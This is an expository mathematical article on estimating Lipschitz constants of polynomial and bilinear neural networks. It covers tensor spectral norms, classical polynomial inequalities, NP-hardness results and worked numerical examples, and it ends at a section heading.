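# Lipschitz constant estimation for polynomial and bilinear networks

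## What are polynomial and bilinear networks, and what does their Lipschitz constant measure?

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each class. Most networks alternate linear maps, which multiply the list by a matrix of trained weights, with a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately, most commonly ReLU, max(0, t). A polynomial network uses only linear maps and multiplications or powers, so every output is a polynomial in the inputs, and its coefficients follow from the weights by ordinary algebra.

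The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can move per unit of movement in its input. If the constant is 5, two inputs at distance 0.1 have outputs at distance at most 0.5. Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864, in a study of Fourier series (Brau, Piras et al., *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Machine-learning researchers began using the constant because trained classifiers often change their answer after a change to the input too small for a person to see. If they know the constant, they can use the gap between a classifier's two highest scores to calculate a distance within which the input can move without changing the answer.

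### Networks made of products

The simplest case is the bilinear layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)),

where W, V and P are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. It is a gated linear unit, a standard component of language models, with the nonlinear function taken out. If w is a row of W and v the matching row of V, their product is (w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. That is a quadratic form, meaning a sum of terms x_i x_j with fixed coefficients, and P merely adds such forms together.

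For a two-variable example, let W have rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), let V have rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and let P double the second entry. The products are (x₁+x₂)(x₁−x₂) and x₁x₂, so the layer outputs

(x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂).

This is the squaring map on the complex numbers. The matrix wvᵀ for the first output has both rows equal to (1, −1), but the two off-diagonal entries cancel because x₁x₂ = x₂x₁. In general, only the symmetric part of a coefficient matrix affects the output.

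Each output has its own coefficient matrix. Stacking these matrices gives a third-order tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the pair of inputs. On a ball around the origin, the layer's Lipschitz constant is a norm of this tensor, up to a factor.

A second construction keeps the usual layout of a network but replaces ReLU with a power, t^d. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) is an early study of how many different polynomials such a network can represent. With s hidden layers the output has degree d^s, so three squaring layers give degree 8. (*Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026) writes this degree as r^(L−1), where r is the power and L is the number of layers of weights.) Some definitions, like the one in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks*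 (2024), set the biases, the constants added after each linear map, to zero. Each output is then a homogeneous polynomial, meaning that all its terms have the same total degree.

Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, keep the biases and work through a case with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The hidden units compute (x₁+2x₂)² and (3x₁+x₂+1)². The first output is twice the first square plus the second, plus 2. The second output is the first square plus twice the second, plus 1. Multiplied out, they are

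11x₁² + 14x₁x₂ + 9x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂ + 3 and
19x₁² + 16x₁x₂ + 6x₂² + 12x₁ + 4x₂ + 3.

Squares and products are interchangeable here. A square is a bilinear layer with W = V, and a product uv equals ((u+v)² − (u−v)²)/4.

A general polynomial of degree N in n inputs needs a tensor with n^N entries per output for its top-degree terms alone. For a 28-by-28 image and degree 4, that is 784⁴, or about 378 billion entries. In *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2020), Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues avoid storing the tensors by building them from a few shared matrices. The two standard ways to do this are the CCP model, which uses a coupled CP decomposition, and the NCP model, which uses a nested coupled CP decomposition. A CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of products of vectors.

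In the tidied form that Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant Improves Polynomial Nets*, use, the CCP model is

f(z) = C((U₁z) ⊙ (U₂z) ⊙ … ⊙ (U_k z)).

All k matrices act on the input in parallel, and k = 2 gives the bilinear layer. With 100 hidden units, the degree-4 image model now has 313,600 weights in its U matrices. For example, with two input variables, one hidden unit, and U₁ = (1, 1), U₂ = (1, −1), U₃ = (1, 0), C = 1, the network is f(z) = (z₁+z₂)(z₁−z₂)z₁ = z₁³ − z₁z₂².

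The original CCP recursion also adds the previous stage to the result at every step, which produces terms of lower degree. Stage n is (V_n z) ⊙ y + y, where y is the previous stage. This equals (V_n z + 1) ⊙ y, so appending a constant 1 to the input turns the extra term into one more column of weights. The same method absorbs biases into the weights in both CCP models and bilinear layers.

The NCP model nests its multiplications:

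x₁ = (A₁z) ⊙ s₁, x_n = (A_n z) ⊙ (S_n x_{n−1}), f(z) = Cx_k.

The matrices S_n mix the hidden units between multiplications, which the CCP model does not do. For a degree-2 example, let A₁ and A₂ be the identity and s₁ = (1, 1), so that x₁ = z. Let S₂ have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let C add the two entries. The output is z₁(z₁+z₂) + z₂(z₁−z₂) = z₁² + 2z₁z₂ − z₂².

### Why anyone uses them

One reason to use polynomial networks is encryption. Leveled fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but the protocols support only additions and multiplications. Engineers must therefore replace an ordinary network's activation functions with polynomial approximations before running it on encrypted data. Zhu and colleagues point out that polynomial networks don't need this step.

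Researchers have tried these models at scale mainly on images. Chrysos and colleagues trained theirs to generate images, verify faces and represent 3D meshes, and got good results without activation functions. Their best results, state of the art in 2020, came from versions that added activation functions. Those versions are not polynomials, so a theory of polynomial networks does not cover them. Work on networks without activation functions has continued. For instance, *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition* (2023) adds a regularization matrix to the CCP recursion.

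Bilinear layers also interest researchers who want to understand a network's computation from its weights, and computing a Lipschitz constant from the weights is part of the same effort. Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of each digit's coefficient matrix in small classifiers of handwritten digits, and found recognizable strokes in them. They also used the eigenvectors to detect overfitting and construct adversarial examples. Their classifiers have a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear head, so the scores are quadratic in the pixels. A language model with bilinear layers contains attention and normalization as well, so the whole model is not a polynomial.

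### The constant as a largest derivative

Fix a set X of inputs and a way of measuring distance. The Lipschitz constant of f on X is the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X.

Most of the literature uses either the ordinary Euclidean distance or the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance suits images because bounding it limits how much each pixel can change.

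Checking every pair of inputs is hopeless, and calculus replaces pairs with single points. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The operator norm of a matrix M is the largest length ‖Mv‖ over all vectors v of length 1, in other words the most that M can stretch anything. For Euclidean lengths it is the largest singular value, also known as the spectral norm. For ℓ∞ lengths it is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. If X is open and convex and f is differentiable, then

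L = the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over x in X.

For polynomials, including the boundary of X makes no difference because the derivatives are continuous. When the network has a single output, the Jacobian has one row, which is the gradient. Its operator norm is the dual norm of the gradient, meaning the largest value of ∇f(x)·v over vectors v of norm 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the sum of absolute values.

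Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) prove the one-output case in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, and their two-part argument also works for several outputs.

- To see that L is no larger than the supremum, walk from x to y in a straight line. The total change in f is the integral of J(x + t(y−x))(y−x) for t from 0 to 1, and the integrand is never longer than the supremum times ‖y−x‖.
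- To see that L is no smaller, pick any point z in X and the direction v that J(z) stretches most. A short step of length h along v stays inside X, because X is open. As h shrinks, the change in f divided by h approaches J(z)v, whose length is ‖J(z)‖.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extends the formula to functions with corners, such as ReLU networks, and to any pair of norms.

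The first half requires X to be convex, because otherwise the straight line may leave X. Luo (2025) notes in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* that without convexity the supremum gives only a lower bound on L. For example, let f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ on the union of two short intervals, one within 0.01 of 0 and the other within 0.01 of 1. The slope 6x(1−x) has magnitude at most about 0.06 on both intervals, but f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so the Lipschitz constant on the union is at least 1. Balls and cubes are convex, so this problem does not arise on them.

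The bilinear layer above has a Jacobian with rows (2x₁, −2x₂) and (2x₂, 2x₁), which rotates every vector and stretches it by exactly 2‖x‖. By the formula, its Lipschitz constant on the Euclidean ball of radius R is therefore 2R. On the same ball, the constant is 3R² for the CCP example and 2√2·R for the NCP example. For the bilinear layer in the ℓ∞ norm, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the largest absolute row sum of the Jacobian is 4, so the constant is 4. Because the constant depends on the norm and the set of inputs, it means very little unless both are stated.

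### No polynomial is Lipschitz everywhere, except the linear ones

The function f(x) = x² has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole real line, because the slope between two different inputs x and y is (x² − y²)/(x − y) = x + y, which can be arbitrarily large. On the interval from −R to R, the Lipschitz constant is 2R.

A polynomial of degree 2 or more is not Lipschitz over the whole input space. Along some straight line it still has degree at least 2, so its slope along that line is a nonconstant polynomial of one variable, which is unbounded. The cause is the multiplication of quantities that vary. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) observe in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that the product of a matrix and a vector is not Lipschitz when both may vary. An ordinary linear layer is Lipschitz because its matrix is fixed.

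ReLU networks, by contrast, have a finite Lipschitz constant on the whole input space. The slope of max(0, t) is 0 or 1, so its constant is 1. A linear map's constant is its operator norm, and a composition of Lipschitz maps is Lipschitz. The same reasoning applies to every network with Lipschitz activations, and *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) starts from this fact to build Lipschitz functions. Dot-product attention is the well-known exception among mainstream components. It multiplies functions of the input by one another and, according to Luo, is also Lipschitz only locally.

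For a polynomial network, a "global" Lipschitz constant has to mean the constant on a stated ball or cube that contains every admissible input. Zhu and colleagues state their ℓ∞ bounds for inputs with all entries between −1 and 1, a natural range for pixels. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) studies networks whose units are ratios of polynomials, and likewise gives a bound only on an interval from −B to B, with B around 3 when a normalization layer comes first.

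The Lipschitz constant depends strongly on the size of the set when the degree is high. If f is homogeneous of degree k, its derivatives are homogeneous of degree k−1, so the constant on a ball of radius R around the origin is R^(k−1) times the constant on the unit ball. Three squaring layers without biases give k = 8, so doubling the radius multiplies the constant by 2⁷, or 128.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and local constants

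The small network of Alexandr and colleagues illustrates how Lipschitz estimates work. Its second output has gradient (38x₁ + 16x₂ + 12, 16x₁ + 12x₂ + 4). We measure inputs and outputs in ℓ∞ distance on the cube from −1 to 1, so the dual norm of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. At the origin this sum is 12 + 4 = 16, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 16. No term can exceed its coefficient in size on the cube, so the sum is at most 38 + 16 + 12 + 16 + 12 + 4 = 98, which it attains at the corner (1, 1). The corresponding sum for the first output never exceeds 76, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is exactly 98.

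Here the coefficients are all positive, so one corner makes every term large at once. In a real network the signs conflict, and there can be a wide gap between the largest value found at any point and the smallest proven upper bound. Checking every corner would suffice for a quadratic network in ℓ∞ distance, but a cube with 784 coordinates has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, which is too many to check.

Sampling gradients gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Latorre and colleagues evaluated gradients at 50,000 random points for a network trained on handwritten digits, and the largest norm was 84.2, so the true constant is at least that. Running an optimizer from the sampled points usually finds a larger norm, but this is still a lower bound unless someone proves that it is the global maximum.

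Only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can certify a limit on how far a network's scores move. If the true constant is 98 and an engineer uses 16, the claim that a step of 0.1 moves the scores by at most 1.6 is false for some input. Using 200 would give a valid guarantee, though a weaker one than necessary. Lower bounds help judge how tight an upper bound is, since the true constant lies between them. Jordan and Dimakis reviewed the estimators available for ReLU networks in 2020 and found only upper bounds and heuristics that guarantee neither an upper nor a lower bound.

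A local Lipschitz constant is the constant on a small set around one input, and it can be far smaller than the global constant. For x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the global constant is 2, while the local constant within 0.1 of the origin is 0.2. Smaller constants give larger safe distances, so local bounds make better certificates when computing them is feasible. However, a local bound requires having the input and must be computed again for each new one. The global constant depends only on the weights and the stated set, so it can be computed without data and holds for inputs in that set that nobody has collected yet.

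### What NP-hard means here

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". One example is deciding whether a graph contains 50 points all joined to one another, since a proposed set of 50 points is easy to check even though it may be hard to find. An algorithm is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

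Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network in the Euclidean norm is below a given number. Jordan and Dimakis showed that for ReLU networks the constant is hard even to approximate in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

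None of this transfers automatically to polynomial networks. The only functions that both ReLU and polynomial networks can compute are linear, so a hardness proof for one family doesn't settle whether the problem is hard for the other. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case over all possible weights, so the problem can still be easy for many individual networks, as it was in the examples above.

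## Which quantity of the weights is the Lipschitz constant?

In Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant of a bilinear layer without biases on a ball of radius R is 2R times the spectral norm of its coefficient tensor. This norm equals the length of the longest output the layer gives for an input of length 1. Both facts follow from the Jacobian formula in a few lines, and they largely determine which cases are easy to compute. In ℓ∞ distance, the constant is a different quantity and is harder to compute.

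### From the Jacobian to a tensor norm

Write output k of the layer as xᵀB_k x, with B_k symmetric. In terms of the weights, B_k is the sum over hidden units a of P_ka(w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ)/2, where w_a and v_a are rows of W and V. The derivative of xᵀB_k x in a direction v is 2xᵀB_k v, so this is entry k of J(x)v. The length of any vector equals its largest inner product with a unit vector u, which gives

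‖J(x)v‖ = max over unit u of 2 Σ_k u_k xᵀB_k v.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of this expression over unit vectors v and over x in the ball. Since the expression is linear in x, the maximum lies on the boundary, where x is R times a unit vector. Hence

L = 2R · max Σ_k u_k xᵀB_k v, over unit vectors u, x and v.

The maximum on the right is the spectral norm of the third-order tensor whose slices are the B_k. The spectral norm of a tensor is the largest value its multilinear form takes on unit vectors, one for each index. For a matrix, it is the largest singular value.

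One of the three vectors is redundant. Fix u and let M = Σ_k u_k B_k, which is a symmetric matrix. The largest value of xᵀMv over unit x and v is the largest absolute eigenvalue of M, and an eigenvector reaches it with v = x or v = −x. So it is enough to maximize |Σ_k u_k xᵀB_k x|, and maximizing over u turns the sum back into a length:

L = 2R · max over unit x of ‖f(x)‖.

Half of this follows from scaling. Multiplying a unit input x by 1+h multiplies the output by (1+h)², so for small h the output moves at a rate of 2‖f(x)‖ per unit of input movement. The less obvious half is that no step in any direction, anywhere in the ball, moves the output faster than scaling up the unit input with the longest output.

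The squaring map (x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂) has output length ‖x‖², which is 1 on the unit circle, so L = 2R, as before. The same layer shows why the B_k have to be symmetric. For its first output, the raw matrix wvᵀ has spectral norm 2 but its symmetric part has norm 1, so using the raw matrix would double the constant for that output.

### Banach's theorem and higher degrees

A homogeneous polynomial f of degree d also has exactly one symmetric tensor T, with d indices, such that f(x) = T(x, …, x). For the CCP example z₁³ − z₁z₂², the entry of T at (1,1,1) is 1, and the entries at (1,2,2), (2,1,2) and (2,2,1) are −1/3. The derivative of f at x in direction v is d·T(x, …, x, v), as Chatzakou and Sarantopoulos (2020) recall in *Bernstein and Markov-type inequalities for polynomials on L_p(μ) spaces*. The argument for bilinear layers then gives L = d·R^(d−1) times the largest |T(x, …, x, v)| over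 unit x and v.

Stefan Banach proved in 1938 that for a symmetric form on Euclidean space, d separate unit vectors can do no better than a single unit vector in all d places. The largest |T(x, …, x, v)| lies between those two maxima, so all three are equal and

L = d·R^(d−1)·‖T‖ = d·R^(d−1) · max over unit x of |f(x)|.

For d = 2 Banach's theorem is just the eigenvector argument above. For higher d, Chatzakou and Sarantopoulos give a short proof, which amounts to walking around a circle. Take a unit vector x, and let y be the unit vector along the part of the gradient of f at x that is perpendicular to x. On the circle x cos t + y sin t, f becomes a trigonometric polynomial g(t) of degree at most d, and |g| never exceeds M, the largest |f| on the sphere. Szegő's inequality says that every such g satisfies

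g′(t)² + d²g(t)² ≤ d²M².

At t = 0, g′ is the length of the part of the gradient perpendicular to x. The part along x is d·f(x), because f scales with the d-th power of the length of its input. The left side is the squared length of the gradient by Pythagoras, so the gradient has length at most dM. Induction on the number of separate vectors then proves the whole theorem.

Polynomials can reach this bound at very different sets of points. In *Functional norms, condition numbers and numerical algorithms in algebraic geometry*, Cucker, Ergür and Tonelli-Cueto (2021) work out the polynomial that equals cos(dθ) at angle θ on the unit circle. Its gradient has length d everywhere on the circle, while the gradient of x₁^d has length d only at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both polynomials have Lipschitz constant d on the unit disc.

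If f has several outputs, all of degree d, applying the identity to u·f for each unit vector u gives L = d·R^(d−1)·max‖f(x)‖, where the maximum is over unit inputs x. Three squaring layers without biases have d = 8, so L is 8R⁷ times that maximum. The formula is the same for CCP, NCP and a stack of layers, and using it doesn't require writing out T. One forward pass on a unit input x gives the lower bound d·R^(d−1)·‖f(x)‖ on L.

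The identity holds on the unit ball. On the unit sphere, d‖T‖ is still an upper bound, as Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) prove in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They change T(x, …, x) into T(y, …, y) one argument at a time, and each of the d replacements changes the value by at most ‖x−y‖·‖T‖. The Lipschitz constant on the sphere can be smaller than this bound. For example, the polynomial ‖x‖² has Lipschitz constant 2 on the unit ball but 0 on the sphere, where it is constant. A network whose inputs all have the same length, for example after normalization, may therefore have a Lipschitz constant below d‖T‖ on those inputs.

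### Biases and mixed degrees

Biases add terms of lower degree, and then the largest output no longer determines the constant. Adding 100 to every output changes the largest output and leaves the Lipschitz constant alone. What survives is an inequality. If P has degree at most d and |P| ≤ M on the unit ball, then at every x inside the ball

‖∇P(x)‖ ≤ M · min(d/√(1−‖x‖²), d²).

In 1928, Oliver Kellogg proved that a polynomial P of degree d with |P| ≤ M on a ball of radius R has Lipschitz constant L ≤ d²M/R there, extending a bound that A. A. Markov had found for one variable in 1889. Shifting P by a constant doesn't change L, so we can assume that P has maximum M and minimum −M on the ball. These values differ by 2M and occur at points at most 2R apart, so L ≥ M/R. The range of the output therefore determines L to within a factor of d², which is 4 for a quadratic and 64 for three squaring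 layers.

Both ends of that range occur. A linear function has L = M/R. The polynomial 2x² − 1 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and has slope 4, which is d², at x = 1. The factor is this large only near the boundary. For degree 8, Kellogg's first bound is 9.2M at half the radius, whereas the bound at the edge is 64M.

Another approach, used by Bubeck and colleagues, is to split the polynomial into one tensor T_q for each degree q. Summing q·‖T_q‖·R^(q−1) over the degrees gives an upper bound on L, but the bound can be very loose because it ignores cancellation between degrees. For example, the eighth Chebyshev polynomial, 128x⁸ − 256x⁶ + 160x⁴ − 32x² + 1, has Lipschitz constant 64 on the interval from −1 to 1. The sum gives 1024 + 1536 + 640 + 64 = 3264, which is 51 times the true constant.

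Biases make the Lipschitz constant of a single quadratic output only slightly harder to compute. The gradient becomes 2Bx + b for a fixed vector b, and maximizing its length over a ball is a trust-region problem, which standard optimization routines solve to global optimality.

### A squaring layer and the 2→4 norm

Consider the layer (Ax)⊙(Ax), which squares every entry of Ax. The squared length of its output is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of Ax. The length is therefore ‖Ax‖₄², where the 4-norm of a vector is the fourth root of that sum. By the identity, the Lipschitz constant on the unit ball is

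L = 2 · max over unit x of ‖Ax‖₄² = 2‖A‖²_{2→4},

where the 2→4 norm of A is the largest 4-norm of Ax over unit vectors x.

The 2→4 norm is never larger than the spectral norm of A, and it can be smaller. Let A have three rows, (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. For every unit x, the squares of the entries of Ax add up to 3/2 and their fourth powers add up to 9/8. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 2√(9/8), or about 2.12, whereas 2 times the squared spectral norm is 3. These differ because the layer spreads every input over several hidden units. They would be equal if some unit input that A stretches the most activated only one hidden unit.

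A singular value decomposition finds the spectral norm of a large matrix in seconds, but the 2→4 norm is NP-hard to compute.

### One output, or the difference of two scores

With one quadratic output the tensor is a matrix B, and the constant is 2R times the largest absolute eigenvalue of B. The same formula applies to the margin of a classifier, the difference between the predicted class's score and another class's score. The classifier changes its answer when this margin falls below zero. If the scores are xᵀB_a x and xᵀB_b x, the margin is xᵀ(B_a − B_b)x, which is also a single quadratic form, so its constant can be computed without a tensor norm. A ten-class classifier with one bilinear layer has 45 pairs of classes. For 28-by-28 images that means finding the extreme eigenvalues of 45 matrices of size 784 by 784, which a laptop can do in seconds.

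A small case shows what is gained. Let the two scores be 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and −x₁² + 2x₂². Their difference is 3x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂², with the matrix

B = [3, 1; 1, −2].

The eigenvalues are (1 ± √29)/2, or about 3.19 and −2.19, so the margin has Lipschitz constant 6.39 on the unit disc. The vector of both scores has maximum length 2.50 there, so the layer as a whole has constant 5.00. Multiplying this joint constant by √2 gives a bound of 7.07 for the margin. Using the eigenvalue takes less computation and gives a tighter bound.

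The easy case does not extend beyond quadratics. A single cubic output gives a symmetric third-order tensor, whose spectral norm is NP-hard to compute, as Hillar and Lim showed in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (2013). Two bilinear layers in a row produce quartic outputs. For a single quartic output, Majumdar (2026) proves in *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard* that comparing the tensor's spectral norm with a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

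### What the eigenvalues of trained networks look like

The eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues computed for each digit come from a matrix of this kind, Q = Σ_k u_k B_k, where u is the direction that produces the digit's score. They split the score into separate squares,

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)²,

with eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular unit eigenvectors v_i. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were of any size. The top eigenvectors were also stable from one training run to the next, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept just ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy.

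Low rank makes it easier to bound what an explanation leaves out. If an explanation of a score keeps only the k eigenvalues largest in absolute value, the dropped part is a quadratic form whose largest absolute eigenvalue is |λ_{k+1}|. On a ball of radius R, its value is at most |λ_{k+1}|R² and its Lipschitz constant is 2R|λ_{k+1}|. Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs by quantifying the weights that a circuit leaves out, and this calculation does so for one output of one bilinear layer.

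One of their experiments decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" scores of a classifier, which was a puzzle from an interpretability contest. The classifier outputs "true" if an image resembles a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The difference had one large positive eigenvalue, the others were small, and the top eigenvector was enough to do the task. Because this model had biases, the gradient of the difference is 2Qx + b, so the eigenvalue alone does not give the Lipschitz constant.

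The classifiers multiply the pixels by an embedding matrix E before the bilinear layer, and the published eigenvalues are those of Q, which acts on the embedded pixels. A Lipschitz constant with respect to the original pixels depends instead on EᵀQE, whose nonzero eigenvalues generally differ from those of Q unless the rows of E are perpendicular unit vectors.

A constant over a whole ball also covers directions in which real images never vary. In models trained without regularization, the top eigenvectors put weight on pixels at the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues built an adversarial mask from such a pattern, and it caused misclassifications even though they applied it only to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. An estimate based on typical digits could easily miss this weakness, but the eigenvalues reflect it. Training with noise added to the inputs gave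 more digit-like eigenvectors and fewer large eigenvalues.

However, a network with fewer large eigenvalues is not necessarily smooth. Bubeck and colleagues consider n random points on the unit sphere in D dimensions, with random labels of +1 and −1. They show that, with high probability, a quadratic form of rank k that fits all the labels must have an eigenvalue of absolute value at least c√(nD)/k, where c is a fixed constant. Fitting the labels requires the absolute eigenvalues to add up to at least a certain total, so if fewer are nonzero, they must be larger on average. Halving the rank doubles the lower bound. Digit labels are not random, so the theorem sets no limit for the classifiers above, but it does show that low rank is not evidence of a small Lipschitz constant.

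The same calculation applies to single layers of language models. Pearce and colleagues found a feature in a small bilinear transformer that responds to phrases like "not good", and its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The feature's quadratic form therefore has Lipschitz constant 2R × 0.66 = 1.32R as a function of that layer's input, but this does not bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole model.

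For networks made only of bilinear layers, Pearce and colleagues repeat the decomposition from the last layer back to the input, using each eigenvector of one layer as an output direction for the layer before it. This rewrites the network exactly as a tree whose size grows exponentially with depth. The tree does not give the Lipschitz constant, because different branches are usually maximized by different inputs.

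### All ten scores at once

Sometimes we need to bound the change in all the scores together, for instance when the layer feeds into another one. The constant is then the full tensor norm, and the difficulty of computing it depends on the number of outputs. Hu, Jiang and Li (2023), in *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm*, prove that the norm can be computed in polynomial time for any fixed number of outputs ℓ. They guess a value for the norm and write down ℓ + 2 quadratic equations that have a common nonzero solution only if the guess is not too high. They use an algorithm by Alexander Barvinok to decide whether such a solution exists, and refine the guess by bisection.

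Barvinok's algorithm takes p^(O(q²)) steps for p variables and q equations, which is polynomial in p only when q is fixed. Ten classes and 784 pixels give p = 1,579 and q = 12, so the exponent is some multiple of 144. Even if that multiple were 1, the algorithm would take about 10⁴⁶⁰ steps. Hu and colleagues say that nobody can implement this method in practice.

They also have a method that does run. For any fixed u the problem is an ordinary matrix norm, so they lay a grid of directions u over half of the sphere of output weightings, compute the norm of Σ_k u_k B_k at each grid point and keep the largest. For a relative error ε, this takes about

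(π²(ℓ−1)/(8ε))^((ℓ−1)/2)

matrix norms. With ten outputs that is roughly 1.6 billion for an error of 10%, and 5 × 10¹³ for an error of 1%. At a hundredth of a second per norm, one processor would need about six months for the 10% answer.

With fewer outputs the method is practical. On random tensors with slices of size 50 by 50, Hu and colleagues needed 15 seconds to guarantee an error of at most 0.1% with three outputs. For a 10% guarantee, five outputs took 47 seconds, six took 395 and seven took about 7,000. In tests on tensors whose norms they knew, the actual error was around a third of the guaranteed maximum. The largest value on the grid is a lower bound on the norm, but dividing it by 1−ε gives the upper bound needed for a certificate.

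A small number of outputs helps only quadratic layers. The theorem for higher-order tensors requires all but two dimensions to be fixed, but a cubic output has three that grow with the number of inputs.

L is easier to compute if we measure the change in the scores by the largest change in any one of them. We can then handle each output separately, and L is 2R times the largest absolute eigenvalue of any B_k. Ten classes require ten eigenvalue problems. Cucker and colleagues measure systems of polynomials this way and use the fact that the norm can be computed efficiently for quadratic equations, although they work over the complex numbers. So for a quadratic layer with Euclidean input distance, computing L is hard only when many outputs are combined into one Euclidean length.

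### Pixel-by-pixel distances

Measuring the *input* in ℓ∞ distance has the opposite effect. Let every input lie between −1 and 1, and take a single output xᵀBx. The gradient is 2Bx and its dual norm is the sum of absolute values, so

L = 2 · max of ‖Bx‖₁ over x in the cube = 2‖B‖_{∞→1}.

The ∞→1 norm of B is the maximum of ‖Bx‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Bx, over the cube of vectors x whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. Since ‖Bx‖₁ is convex in x, some corner of the cube gives the maximum, but finding that corner is NP-hard, so the problem is hard even with a single quadratic output.

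For the matrix B = [3, 1; 1, −2], we need to check only two corners, because x and −x give the same value. At (1, 1), Bx = (4, −1), and at (1, −1), Bx = (2, 3). The absolute values sum to 5 in both cases, so L = 2 × 5 = 10. The largest absolute eigenvalue still gives an upper bound, because ‖B‖_{∞→1} is at most that eigenvalue times the number of inputs. Here the bound on L is 2 × 2 × 3.19 = 12.8. With 784 pixels, the bound can be up to 784 times too large.

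Banach's theorem fails as well. The largest output of this form on the square is 3.5, at (1, 0.5). Twice that is 7, but the true constant is 10, so a certificate based on 7 would be wrong. Chatzakou and Sarantopoulos give the extreme case, x₁² − x₂², whose largest output on the square is 1 and whose constant is 4. They also report that L = 2·max|f| holds for every quadratic form on the unit ball of a real normed space only when the norm comes from an inner product, as the Euclidean norm does. Victor Lomonosov conjectured this in 1990, and Carlos Benítez and Yannis Sarantopoulos proved it in 1993.

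Chatzakou and Sarantopoulos report a bound on the error. For a homogeneous polynomial of degree d and any norm, L on the unit ball is at most d^(d/2)/(d−1)^((d−1)/2) times d·max|f|. This factor is 2 for quadratics, 3.1 for degree 4 and 4.5 for degree 8. *A Note on Sharp Multivariate Bernstein- and Markov-Type Inequalities* (2022) restates a later theorem of Sarantopoulos that extends Kellogg's factor of d², for polynomials with biases, to other norms. An upper bound on a network's outputs over the cube therefore still gives an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant there. But finding the largest output over the cube is NP-hard, even for a quadratic.

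## Why is the exact constant NP-hard to compute?

For Euclidean distances, the Lipschitz constant of a bilinear layer on the unit ball is twice the length of its longest output for a unit input. For some layers whose weights are all 0 or 1, finding that output amounts to finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph, a classic NP-hard problem. Computing the exact constant is therefore NP-hard even for layers with very simple weights.

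### The clique network

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of vertices. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair has an edge, and ω stands for the number of vertices in the largest clique. The clique network of a graph takes one input x_i for each vertex and outputs x_i x_j for every edge {i, j}. As a bilinear layer, it has one hidden unit per edge. The row of W for that edge has a 1 in position i, the row of V has a 1 in position j, all other entries are 0, and P is the identity matrix. Its Lipschitz constant on the unit ball is

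L = √(2(1 − 1/ω)).

For a graph with a single edge, the output is x₁x₂ and its gradient is (x₂, x₁), which has the same length as the input. So L = 1, which agrees with the formula for ω = 2.

For a triangle, the outputs are x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. If x is a unit vector, their squares add up to ½(1 − x₁⁴ − x₂⁴ − x₃⁴). The fourth powers add up to at least 1/3, with equality when x₁² = x₂² = x₃². The longest output vector therefore has length 1/√3, and L is twice that, 2/√3 ≈ 1.155. The formula gives the same value for ω = 3.

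More edges do not necessarily mean a larger constant. If we split 100 vertices into two halves and join every vertex in one half to every vertex in the other, the graph has 2,500 edges but no triangle, so its network still has L = 1. Joining all 100 vertices to one another gives 4,950 edges and L = 1.407. The constant stays below √2 for every graph.

### The Motzkin–Straus theorem

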